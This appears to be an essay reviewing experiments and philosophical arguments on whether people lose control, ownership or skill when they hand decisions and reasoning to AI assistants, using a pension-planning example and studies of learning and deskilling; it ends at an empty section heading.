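If people pay for control because they dislike being subject to another person, they should not pay for it when the alternative is a machine. Ferreira and colleagues tested this with 274 principals in France and Japan, using the same two-part experiment. Some principals faced a human agent, some faced a computer program, and some faced a program that decided on behalf of a person who only received the payoffs. The principals knew that the program would pick the project that paid its own side more and would draw its effort level at random.

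The premium persisted. In France it was about 41 points with a human agent and 37 with the program alone; in Japan it was about 19 and 41, respectively. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that people mainly valued self-reliance, meaning carrying out their own decision, rather than power over someone else or independence from them. The program's random effort doesn't explain the result, because the method compares payoffs at a fixed effort level. Still, a random number generator is a poor model of an assistant that has studied the options.

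Two other experiments suggest that people care less about control when the alternative is chance. When Freundt and colleagues replaced the other person with a coin toss, the average premium fell by half. In *Delegating decisions to a lottery can reduce preference for control* (Estache, Foucart and Georgalos, 2025), people solved tasks and then chose whose answer would determine their pay. They preferred their own answer to a partner's, but not to a lottery that gave each answer an even chance. The lottery may have been easier to accept because it could still pick their own answer.

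In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) asked people how willing they were to delegate hiring and forecasting decisions to an AI agent and, separately, to a human one. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did, but they delegated more readily to the AI than to the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf argue that algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use algorithms even when they outperform people, may come less from distrust of machines than from a general wish to decide for oneself. The results fit that explanation, but participants would also have delegated too little if they didn't quite believe the performance figures.

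Other people may mind the delegation more than the person who delegates. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which lenders were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a human. But borrowers were less likely to repay a loan when the lender had delegated the decision, especially to an algorithm, because, they said, the lender had put in too little effort. The lender therefore has a financial reason to keep the decision, apart from any value they place on deciding for themselves.

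People are sometimes willing to give up control. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, finds that people sometimes underuse good AI systems, partly out of concern for their autonomy, and sometimes rely too much on bad ones.

*Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) directly compared the wish for control with the wish for good results in three experiments with 841 participants. In the first, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income through either an algorithm or a human expert. Each would either recommend investments and wait for approval or invest automatically, and each promised a return of either 3 or 21 percent. Participants rated which one they would choose on a seven-point scale.

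A higher return from either adviser moved the average rating by more than two points in that adviser's favour, while having the final say moved it by only 0.5 to 0.7 points. Participants showed no clear preference between human and algorithm overall. The small effect of control may not hold in general, because a gap of 18 percentage points in returns would outweigh most other concerns. With returns of 6 and 7 percent, the final say might have counted for more. Participants also only imagined the investment, so they gave up nothing by keeping control.

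People's willingness to delegate also depends on what the machine is trying to do. Suraci, Cubitt, Starmer and a co-author offered people two kinds of algorithm for choosing between lotteries. Most people were happy from the start to delegate to one that picked the lottery with the highest average payoff. Fewer would delegate to one that used their past choices to work out what they would pick themselves, while avoiding clear mistakes. After an algorithm earned them nothing, people became more likely to abandon it if it was the second kind, but not the first. The researchers ruled out dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices as a main cause of the difference.

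This complicates the proposal by Ludwig and colleagues, whose algorithms would aim at each person's considered choice. People may be reluctant to let software infer how much risk they want, even when they gladly let it do arithmetic. Or they may find it easier to trust a rule they understand. If the second explanation is right, showing people how the software inferred their preferences might help.

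### Wanting the final say without the reasoning

These experiments measure in money how much people value making the final decision. They do not show how much people value doing the reasoning, because giving up the decision often did not spare them the reasoning. Bartling and colleagues required every principal to choose a project and an effort level, to be used if she kept the right to decide, before she knew who would decide. Estache and colleagues' participants solved the tasks no matter whose answer determined their pay. People also paid to choose between the coloured shapes, which gave them nothing to reason about.

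A person can want the final say without wanting to do the reasoning. A couple buying a house may be glad to let software search the listings, estimate the repairs and rank the houses, but refuse to let it make an offer. Conversely, a retired engineer may enjoy working out which heating system would suit his house and then leave the decision to his wife.

Wanting to make a decision without doing the reasoning is probably common. Many people will pay to keep a decision, but Dykstra and colleagues found that they give one up more often when keeping it means considering the options. An advisor would best serve someone with both tendencies. In Schaap and colleagues' investment scenario, the algorithm or expert did the reasoning in every version, and people still preferred to have the final say.

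But the final say may be worth less to someone who has done none of the reasoning. If Ferreira and colleagues are right that people pay to carry out their own decision, its value depends largely on whether a recommendation they have accepted feels like their own decision. A worker who approves an assistant's proposed savings rate with one tap has the final say, but she may value it less than if she had worked out the rate herself. The control premiums don't show whether she would, because most of the people who paid them were keeping a choice they had made or would make without advice.

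To measure how much people value doing the reasoning themselves, researchers would have to let them make the final decision and vary who does the reasoning. They could adapt Freundt and colleagues' method by offering people a recommendation as good, by their own standards, as what they would choose unaided. They could then measure what people would pay to work the problem out themselves, or to avoid that work. Most people would probably pay to avoid working out which health plan to choose, while a car enthusiast might pay to work out which car to choose.

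## Is a choice still one's own if a machine did the reasoning?

Many people will pay to make their own decisions, but that doesn't show whether they lose anything important when a machine does the reasoning. There is a good argument that they don't. A worker studies her pension options because she wants a plan that suits her. If a machine finds the plan she would have picked after a month of study, she gets everything the study could have given her and saves a month. Her own wishes still determine the result, since a worker who wanted different things would have got a different plan.

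People also often reason badly on their own. The philosopher Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that people's irrational choices often undermine their own goals, and that governments should therefore prevent many of those choices. Someone who cares only about outcomes can agree that people often choose badly without supporting coercion, because a machine that only recommends a plan leaves people free to refuse it.

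People already rely on much reasoning that they can't follow. In *Inscrutable processes*, the philosopher Marinus Ferreira calls this a division of deliberative labour. Patients take medical advice that they could judge only after years of training, and courts that lack the relevant expertise sometimes adopt another court's conclusion without examining its reasoning. A person who refused all such guidance could achieve only what they could work out for themselves. Ferreira assumes that the guidance works and that its goal is worthwhile, and the argument about the pension plan needs the same assumptions.

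### Two people with the same pension plan

Suppose Nora and Daniel are both 35, work for the same company and have the same pension plan. Each saves 9 percent of their pay, mostly in shares until their mid-fifties and then increasingly in bonds. Nora worked out her plan over several evenings. She holds shares because she has decades to recover from a crash, and she saves 9 percent because she wants to stop working at 62. Daniel accepted the plan when his AI assistant recommended it. He is in the same position as Nora and wants the same things, so he would have chosen the same plan if he had worked it out himself.

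Ferreira would call Nora's position knowing conformity and Daniel's mere conformity, because Daniel follows guidance without knowing what justifies it. Ferreira compares a child who avoids the stove because it is hot with one who avoids it because her parents told her to. Neither gets burnt, but the child who is only obeying has no reason to be careful with a hot iron that her parents never mentioned.

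Daniel could run into the same trouble. If shares fall by a third, Nora will remember that she planned for a crash, while Daniel may panic and sell. If he inherits a house, he may not tell the assistant, because he doesn't know that his savings rate assumes he will pay rent in old age. If his wife asks why so much of their money is in shares, he can only say that the software recommended it.

Someone who cares only about outcomes can fairly reply that these are all bad outcomes that a better assistant would prevent. It could talk Daniel out of selling, ask him every year whether anything has changed, and write his wife an explanation. But these remedies work either by giving Daniel some of Nora's understanding or by keeping him dependent on the assistant for as long as he holds the plan.

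Ferreira denies that mere conformity involves a trade-off. He thinks it lets people succeed despite their ignorance rather than making them ignorant. This is convincing for a patient who could never have trained as a doctor, but less so for Daniel, who could have understood his plan after a few evenings of reading.

Suppose the assistant never fails, and Nora and Daniel both retire at 62 with the same amount of money and are equally content. If Nora still has something that Daniel lacks, that something can't be a better result.

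### What Rawls meant by reflective equilibrium

By Rawls's original definition, Nora has reached reflective equilibrium and Daniel has not. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls was looking for the principles of a just society. He began with considered judgments, such as the conviction that religious intolerance is unjust, and set aside judgments that people make when they are upset or frightened or stand to gain. He then looked for principles that would account for the remaining judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, either may have to change. The result is an equilibrium because the principles and judgments agree, and "it is reflective since we know to what principles our judgments conform", he wrote. He added that further thought could upset it.

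Nora's evenings followed this pattern. She began with a rule, never to take risks with money for her old age, and a wish to retire at 62. She calculated that if she held only safe bonds, she would have to work until 70. She could have given up the wish, but she decided the rule was too broad and now avoids risk only with money she will need within ten years. Under the new rule, she had to move her daughter's college fund out of shares, because the first fees were due in three years.

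Ludwig and colleagues apply the term only to the considered choice, however the person arrives at it. This leaves out the requirement that the person know what the choice is based on, and it ignores how reflection changes a person's standards. Their notation treats what a person cares about as an input to the decision, but Nora's rule changed while she was deciding. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, likewise notes that people partly discover their values by making decisions.

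This is a problem even for someone who cares only about outcomes. If Nora had talked to her cautious father before doing the calculations, she might have kept her rule and given up on retiring early. She might have stood by either conclusion after careful thought, in which case there was no single considered choice for a machine to find.

Ludwig and colleagues can define the term as they like, and the difference often won't matter. Someone who wants the cheapest phone plan with enough data has no principles to revise, so a machine that finds the plan leaves out nothing important. The difference matters more when people don't yet know what they want.

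### Reasons to do the choosing

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that using one's own judgment is part of living well. A person who lets others choose his plan of life, he wrote, needs only an "ape-like" ability to imitate. A person who chooses it himself has to observe, foresee, gather material for a decision, decide, and have the firmness to keep to the decision. Software can now do most of these things. Mill granted that a person might be guided along a good path without doing any of them, but he asked what such a person would be worth as a human being. He imagined machines in human form that built houses, tried court cases and said prayers, and thought it would be a considerable loss to replace people with them.

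Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* applies a similar argument to AI. When software supplies finished answers, people still choose among them, but they no longer work through the problem from the beginning.

Mill's argument counts less against Daniel's assistant than it first appears. He was mainly attacking custom, which pushes everyone towards the same life, whereas the assistant started from what Daniel wants. Mill also thought that people should learn from the experience of others, as long as they interpret it for themselves. And he was writing about a plan of life, which includes when to stop working but hardly the exact split between shares and bonds. Mill could therefore let the machine forecast returns and pick the funds, while expecting Daniel to decide how much comfort to give up now to retire early.

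T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), distinguishes three reasons for wanting an outcome to depend on one's own choice. The first is instrumental. Diners usually know best what they will enjoy, although they may do better to let a friend order if they don't recognise anything on the menu. The second is representative, because people want some outcomes, such as the choice of an anniversary present, to express their own taste or feelings. The third is symbolic, because denying someone a decision that adults normally make for themselves suggests that the person is incompetent.

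The instrumental reason weakens as the machine gets better at predicting what a person will like, but the representative reason doesn't. If a husband's assistant picks a necklace, his wife may love it, but she learns little from it about what he thinks of her. She would learn more if the assistant had only found the shops. Whether there is a symbolic loss depends mainly on who handed over the decision. Daniel chose to use his assistant, so nobody has insulted him. If the company imposed machine-made plans only on workers over sixty, those workers could fairly take offence.

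Most people's reasons for choosing a pension plan themselves are instrumental, meaning that they want to end up with a good plan. This helps explain why leaving the reasoning to a machine seems so harmless. But some people also have representative reasons, meaning that they want the choice to express what they care about. A woman whose father died of lung cancer may want to exclude tobacco companies herself, even if her assistant would have excluded them anyway.

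### Endorsing a choice afterwards

Even if Daniel had good reasons to do the reasoning himself, the plan might still be his own if he didn't. Some theories of autonomy imply that he only has to endorse the plan. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* compares two drug addicts. One wishes he didn't crave the drug, while the other is glad he does and would want the craving back if it faded. Frankfurt held that the willing addict has made the desire his own, and that its source doesn't matter.

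Frankfurt was writing about desires, but the idea extends to recommendations. Daniel's plan would be his own if he considered it and really endorsed it. He wouldn't need to have thought of it himself, just as people can adopt a friend's advice as their own.

But endorsement can be easy to get. Suppose the assistant could write a persuasive case for saving 6, 9 or 12 percent, and Daniel would endorse whichever one he read. His approval would then reflect the assistant's writing more than what he cares about. Gerald Dworkin, who also based autonomy on people's reflection about their own desires, added that manipulation or deception must not have shaped that reflection. This rules out an assistant that lies to Daniel, but it is less clear whether it rules out an honest one that presents only one side.

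John Christman therefore looked at how a desire came about. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he proposed that a desire is a person's own if they would not have resisted its development had they paid attention to it, and if nothing blocked their ability to reflect. Brainwashing fails this test because it interferes with a person's ability to evaluate their desires critically, as Christman noted in an earlier review, *Constructing the Inner Citadel*.

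Christman's test doesn't require Daniel to have done the reasoning himself. He probably wouldn't object to an assistant that had considered his age, his rent and his wish to retire early, but he would object if it had favoured a fund because the fund's provider paid for the recommendation. He might end up with the same plan and endorse it just as strongly in both cases, but the paid recommendation would fail the test. If nobody can tell how the software arrived at its answer, they can't know whether Daniel would have objected.

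### The attributability gap

For Christman, it is enough that Daniel would have accepted the assistant's reasoning if he had seen it. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, requires more. He imagines Susan, a recruiter with many applications for one job. If she read them all herself, her choice would reflect what she values. She wants diversity but sometimes puts team spirit first, and she likes a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. To save time, she uses software that ranks the applicants, but she can't see exactly how it weighs experience against education or what it does with her commitment to diversity.

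Zeiser says there is an attributability gap if Susan follows the ranking. Such a gap arises when a tool's built-in values significantly influence a decision and the person making it has not endorsed those values. Susan's company can still hold her accountable for a bad hire, but the hire doesn't express her judgment.

The gap remains even if the software happens to use exactly Susan's values. Zeiser calls this "incidental alignment" and thinks it isn't enough, because Susan can express her values through the decision only if she knows which values the software used. By that standard, Daniel's decision would fall short too, because he didn't know that his assistant weighed things as he would have. Zeiser's position contradicts the view that only the outcome matters, but a defender of that view could reply that Zeiser describes what is missing without showing why anyone should mind. Zeiser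 also leaves open which decisions need this kind of ownership.

One reason to mind is that some decisions affect other people. A rejected applicant may reasonably expect Susan to be able to explain what counted against him, and a defendant may expect the same of a judge. Daniel's pension mostly affects himself and his family, so many fewer people have a claim to his reasons.

*The Decision No One Authored* objects that "attributability" is the wrong name for the problem, since the company can easily name the recruiter who made the decision. It argues that the decision lacks her own evaluation. The disagreement with Zeiser is largely about words, because Zeiser also uses "attributability" to mean that the decision should reflect the recruiter's value judgments.

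Zeiser suggests three ways to close the gap. The software could show the values built into it so that the user can endorse or reject them, it could let the user set them, or it could provide only facts and leave the evaluation to the user. Even the last option depends on value judgments by the developers. A program that classifies a mole as possibly cancerous leaves the patient and doctor to decide whether to remove it, watch it or do nothing, but its developers still had to decide how to collect the data and how to define what the program looks for. Similarly, if Daniel's assistant forecasts a 90 percent chance that he will have enough money for his pension, somebody has already decided how much is enough.

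Zeiser concludes that attributability may come in degrees, depending on how well the user understands the tool. Daniel could therefore make the plan more his own without repeating all of Nora's work. He could ask what income the forecast assumes and raise it if it is too low.

### Does doing the work make people keep a choice?

Ownership may also matter for a more practical reason. Nagaraj claims that it makes people happier with a choice and more likely to stick with it. If he is right, Nora may get better results than Daniel from the same plan.

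His evidence for this is thin. He cites a philosophical paper by Zeiser, which doesn't measure anyone's satisfaction, and his own study of OpenStreetMap, an online map that volunteers build. He also mentions research on the IKEA effect, people's tendency to value things more when they have made them themselves.

In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) named people's tendency to value things more when they have made them themselves, and tested it in four experiments. In one, 52 students either assembled a plain black storage box or inspected a preassembled one. They then bid for the box with their own money, under rules that gave them no reason to bid more or less than it was worth to them. The builders bid an average of $0.78 and the others bid $0.48 for identical boxes.

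In another experiment, people who had folded an origami frog or crane bid $0.23 for it, while others would pay only $0.05 for the same pieces. The makers' bids were almost as high as the $0.27 that other people bid for origami by experts. The researchers also asked 14 more students to guess what others would bid for their cranes. The students guessed $0.21, so they seem to have believed that their work was good.

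In the third experiment, 118 students worked in pairs with small Lego sets and bid on both their own set and their partner's.

| What the students did | Average bid for their own set | Average bid for their partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received the set already built | $0.32 | $0.26 |
| Built the set | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built the set and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

Only the students who had built a set and left it intact bid clearly more for their own. Those who took theirs apart had handled the pieces for longer, so neither the time spent nor the handling explains the difference. In the last experiment, 39 students worked on storage boxes. Those who finished bid $1.46, while those who had to stop two steps early bid $0.59. Norton and colleagues conclude that people value their work more only when they complete it successfully.

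The samples were small, but Sarstedt and colleagues found the effect again in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) and traced it to a feeling of ownership.

We may not learn much about decisions from experiments with boxes and Lego. Norton and colleagues deliberately chose products that the builders couldn't customise, and the students assembled their boxes from printed instructions. They did the work without deciding anything, so in that respect they were more like Daniel than Nora. The experiments don't show that reasoning creates a feeling of ownership, and if following instructions is enough to create one, Daniel might get it from filling in his own pension forms.

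People can also value their own work when it is poor. The people who folded origami overrated models that others saw as nearly worthless paper. If people overrate their own decisions in the same way, they will stick with bad pension plans as well as good ones.

*MyPortfolio* (Brunner, Gamm and Mill, 2022) tested the effect on investments. Each participant built one of two portfolios by selecting assets and adjusting their weights until it matched a given level of risk and return. Participants then received both portfolios, with the same information about each, and valued each one. They felt more attached to the one they had built but valued it only 0.14 percent more, a difference that could easily be chance. The results make a difference of more than about half a percent unlikely. After gains or losses, participants were also no more or less likely to sell the portfolio they had built.

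This is closer to a pension than a storage box is, and it suggests that people can feel they own an investment without treating it differently. But the researchers had set the target in advance, so again the participants did the work without choosing what they wanted. Brunner and colleagues mention a 2021 experiment by Ashtiani and colleagues in which investors who helped select their portfolios did less panic selling. This supports Nagaraj better than any of the furniture experiments do, because it concerns both choosing and sticking with the choice. It also suggests that Daniel's assistant should involve him in choosing the plan, rather than just giving him some of the work.

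### Helping people inquire

Koralus proposes an AI assistant that engages people by raising questions. He sees two dangers in modern life. People who refuse help may face more decisions than they can handle, while people who accept it may end up living by priorities that come from the software. He thinks AI can help people avoid both if it works more like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students face the important questions but doesn't try to convert them to the tutor's own view.

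On this account, a person can own a change of mind even when someone else prompted it. Suppose someone thinks that any justified true belief counts as knowledge. A tutor describes a man who looks at his watch at noon and correctly believes it is noon, without realising the watch has stopped, and asks whether he knows the time. Most people decide that he doesn't, and so give up their definition. The tutor raised the question, but they changed their minds for reasons they themselves accept.

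Koralus's goal is "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning. A judgment is in this state if considering any of the relevant questions wouldn't change it. Asking questions doesn't guarantee this. He says that in a hurry he might order fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, as he probably would after careful thought. But if the delivery app asks whether he has seen what is most popular today, he may order something else for fear of missing out, which he wouldn't accept as a good reason on reflection. The assistant must therefore aim to help the person find a judgment that will last.

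One objection is that inquiry takes effort, and many choices don't deserve it. An assistant that questioned its user like a tutor about every phone plan and lunch would bring back the work the user wanted to avoid. Koralus partly agrees. He says that unlimited questioning leads to scepticism and paralysis, and that people enjoying dinner with friends needn't ask whether they would have a better time at another table.

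Koralus answers that people can arrange their surroundings so that quick choices are usually good ones. Someone who stocks the fridge with healthy food, for example, can eat whatever is in it without thinking much about health. A judgment can also be in equilibrium before the person has considered any questions, as long as considering them wouldn't change it. So he doesn't require Daniel to repeat Nora's evenings of study. Daniel's confidence in the plan only has to survive the questions that matter, and Daniel has to be willing to consider them when they come up.

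This makes the proposal less demanding than it first sounds, but it leaves the assistant to judge which questions are worth Daniel's time. Koralus describes the features such a system would need but doesn't test one. A sensible rule would be to ask only when the answer could change the choice and the choice is important enough to justify the effort. For a phone plan, that might mean no questions. For the pension, the assistant could do the forecasts itself and ask Daniel when he wants to stop working, what he would give up now to do so, and whether he could watch his savings fall by a third without selling.

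## Does handing over the reasoning weaken a person's own judgment?

Even if Daniel's assistant asks him the right questions and the pension plan is fully his own, he may be less prepared than Nora for the next decision. Her evenings of study gave her practice as well as a plan. People build judgment by making judgments and then finding out how good they were. A machine that does the reasoning can therefore improve today's choice but leave the person less able to make a later one alone.

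In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) theorize that skills fade over weeks to years without use, but that people relearn them much faster than they first learned them. The danger is needing a lapsed skill before there is time to relearn it. That could be disastrous for a pilot whose autopilot fails, but it hardly matters for a cook whose recipe app stops working.

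Daniel could lose three separate things. One is skill, such as the ability to estimate what he will need in retirement. Another is the habit of checking a proposal for mistakes before accepting it. The third is a sense of his own preferences, such as how much risk he can bear. A retired accountant, for example, might keep all her skill but stop checking her software's output.

People may do worse without the machine only because they no longer have its help, even if their own judgment is as good as before. Similarly, a carpenter works more slowly without a power saw, even if using one never made him worse with a handsaw. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, therefore argue that researchers should compare people who have used AI with similar people who had a different kind of help or none.

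### Doing better while learning less

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of practising maths among nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. One group used a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used a tutor version that, according to Knowledge at Wharton, drew on teachers' input and gave hints rather than answers. The third had only its usual materials, such as textbooks. Minutes later, everyone took an exam on similar problems without AI.

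KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reported that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17 percent worse on the exam. Students with the tutor solved 127 percent more practice problems and did about as well on the exam as those without AI. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch.

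Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data and got the same average differences, shown here in points out of 100.

| Help during practice | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | +13.7 | −5.4 |
| Tutor version | +36.1 | −0.4 |

But they doubt that the chatbot caused the lower exam scores. The trial covered only 44 classrooms. Six of the 13 that used the ordinary chatbot had teachers with no classroom in another group, which makes it hard to separate the chatbot's effect from the teacher's. With a method suited to so few classrooms, a gap this large would appear by chance about 11 percent of the time even if the chatbot had no effect. The tutor result is more secure. Students who used the tutor did 36 points better in practice but probably gained no more than about 3 points on the exam, so their practice scores were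 a very poor guide to what they had learned.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people did worse on their own after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI help. In their first experiment, adults worked on 12 fraction problems, one group with GPT-5 in a sidebar and the other without, and then on three more without AI. The AI group solved 57 percent of the last three, and the other group solved 74 percent. This gap is probably too large, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers. The rule excluded only 6 of the 191 people in the AI group, compared with 43 of the 163 in the other.

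A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone without AI at the start. Among the 585 people in the final sample, the AI group solved 71 percent of the last three problems and the others solved 77 percent. The AI group also skipped 10 percent of those problems, compared with 7 percent for the others, though that difference could be due to chance. Up to half of the gap in correct answers might therefore come from people not trying. Participants were paid the same whether or not they solved anything, so they had little reason to persist.

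The difference probably arose because the other group got some practice that the AI group missed. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to have erased anyone's knowledge of fractions. But missing practice would still matter to someone learning a new skill, and Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied that situation in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code. A random half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

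The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 and did not finish significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks within the 35-minute limit, while four of the 26 people in the other group did not. The groups' scores differed most on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how. Shen and Tamkin had told everyone to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged some people to copy code without studying it.

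Other trials found benefits. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also cite a study by Lira and colleagues (2025), in which people wrote better on their own after practising with AI.

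How people use the help may explain some of these differences. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, people who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the assistant write text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. Shen and Tamkin found that four programmers who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39 percent on the quiz, while seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 percent. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, and people who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent.

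But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that such differences matter. People who had the AI but said they never used it solved 89 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent in the group without it. Ignoring the AI can't have taught them more than having no AI, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with.

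People may not notice that they are learning less. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. Participants chose whether to ask, so the help may not have caused the gap. But people's speed with AI overstated how fast they would be without it by an average of 0.22 items a minute. Someone who budgets well with an app could likewise overestimate how well they would budget without it.

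### Losing a skill one already has

The most discussed evidence that experts lose existing skills comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after clinics introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the share of these examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

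This was an observational study. The researchers compared results from ordinary practice and did not randomly assign which doctors would get AI, so anything else that changed over the same period could explain the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several published objections. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection, the study covered only 19 endoscopists, and it did not report how long they spent looking. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly.

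The mix of patients can greatly affect how many polyps doctors find. In the Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56 percent of patients monitored because of earlier polyps or cancer, but in 30 percent of those who came with symptoms. A clinic that sees fewer of the monitored patients will find fewer polyps even if its doctors are as skilled as before.

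Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the first and last periods. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a loss. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. Every doctor also went through the periods in the same order, so other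 changes over time could have hidden an effect of the AI.

Margondai and colleagues cite a study by Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) in which people who had relied more on satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory when they had to navigate without it. A follow-up three years later showed the same link. This fits the case of the woman who can no longer drive to work without her app. But the study was again observational, and people with a poor sense of direction have more reason to use satellite navigation in the first place.

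### The habit of checking

A person who stops checking a machine's advice may also learn its mistakes. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an experiment by Vicente and colleagues (2025) in which medical trainees classified cases, some with advice from an AI that was usually right but always wrong about one type of case. Later, without the AI, the trainees who had received its advice misclassified 26 percent of the cases of that type, compared with 1 percent for trainees who had never used it. Those who had received the advice also made the same mistake on ambiguous cases they had not seen before. On the remaining cases, they did slightly better than the other trainees, so testing only those cases would not have revealed the harm.

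*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports a study in which people judged more accurately while AI was helping them. Over several weeks, their accuracy before they got help in each session did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new items right after using AI declined.

Checking also requires skill, and a programmer who never learned to find errors can't check the AI's code properly, however careful he is. Four of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study repeatedly asked the AI to find errors or confirm that their code was right. They were the slowest group and averaged 24 percent on the quiz.

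### Knowledge of one's own tastes

Most of this evidence concerns skills with right answers, such as solving fraction problems, writing code, and finding adenomas. None of these studies tests whether people who let a machine make personal choices become less sure of what they want.

Handing over the reasoning could plausibly weaken a person's judgment, because people partly discover what they care about by deciding, as Nora did when she revised her rule about risk. If an assistant books all of a man's holidays, he still finds out whether he enjoyed each trip, but he never considers the places it rejected. Margondai and colleagues add that a personalised assistant learns more about its user each time it chooses, while the user gets less practice at choosing. Eventually, the man may be unable to tell whether the assistant is right about what he likes. But the assistant might also send him somewhere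 he would never have considered, and he might learn something new about his tastes.

*Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (Gousopoulos, 2026) comes closest to examining a choice without a right answer. In the study, 270 school students considered how a community should respond to climate change. One group worked with an AI that asked questions and raised counterarguments but would not make the decision for them. Another did the same investigation with printed questions, and a third had ordinary lessons. The AI group's reasoning improved most, especially among students who often checked the AI's claims against the sources.

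This suggests that AI can help people practise weighing competing values. But Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to the groups, so differences between classes may explain part of the result. He also scored the students' reasoning about public policy, which is different from knowing one's own tastes. And because the AI never made the decision, the experiment can't show what happens when people let it decide for them.

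### Algorithms as trainers

Machines can also give people more practice than ordinary life does, which matters because people learn very little from many large decisions. Most people retire only once, for example, and by the time they know whether they saved enough, it is too late to use the lesson. A simulator could take them through twenty retirements in an evening and show them how each one turned out.

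Ludwig and colleagues argue that such practice could teach people to avoid common errors of judgment, a goal that behavioural economists have largely abandoned. They start with Becoming a Man, a Chicago programme in which young men met weekly to discuss biases in their own thinking. In two randomised trials, it cut arrests for violent crime by 45 to 50 percent, which they attribute to the opportunity to practise. But the sessions were expensive because people led them, and participants got only about an hour a week. Software can offer extra practice at almost no cost.

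Dube, MacArthur and Shah (2025) tested a similar course with 2,070 Chicago police officers. In a simulator, officers worked out what was happening in ambiguous situations, decided what to do, and then got feedback on errors in their thinking. The training cut both their use of non-lethal force and their discretionary arrests for minor offences by 23 percent. It also reduced racial disparities in those arrests.

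This is strong evidence for the training because it comes from a randomised trial that measured what officers did on the job. But the simulator was only one part of the course, so the 23 percent figures don't measure its effect alone. Police officers also have many chances to use what they learned because they often face similar situations, while someone who practises choosing a pension may not need the skill for years.

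The benefits of AI teaching can last. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen (2026) with 375 people who held strong misconceptions about psychology. Belief in a misconception was 37 points lower on a 100-point scale right after an AI dialogue that addressed it than after a neutral AI dialogue. Two months later, it was still 21 points lower. The advantage over reading an accurate textbook passage was smaller, at about 10 points at first and 8 points after two months.

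More feedback doesn't always make people better judges overall. Cabitza and Vicente (2026) gave people either AI advice alone or AI support with feedback after every case. Later, without AI, the feedback group got 56 percent of the cases that depended on a hidden clue right, compared with 48 percent for the advice-only group. But the feedback group did worse on the other cases, and overall accuracy was about 66 percent in one group and 65 percent in the other. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues note that feedback may simply have made people more willing to say yes, which was the right answer for every case with the hidden clue.

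### Which abilities does a person need to keep?

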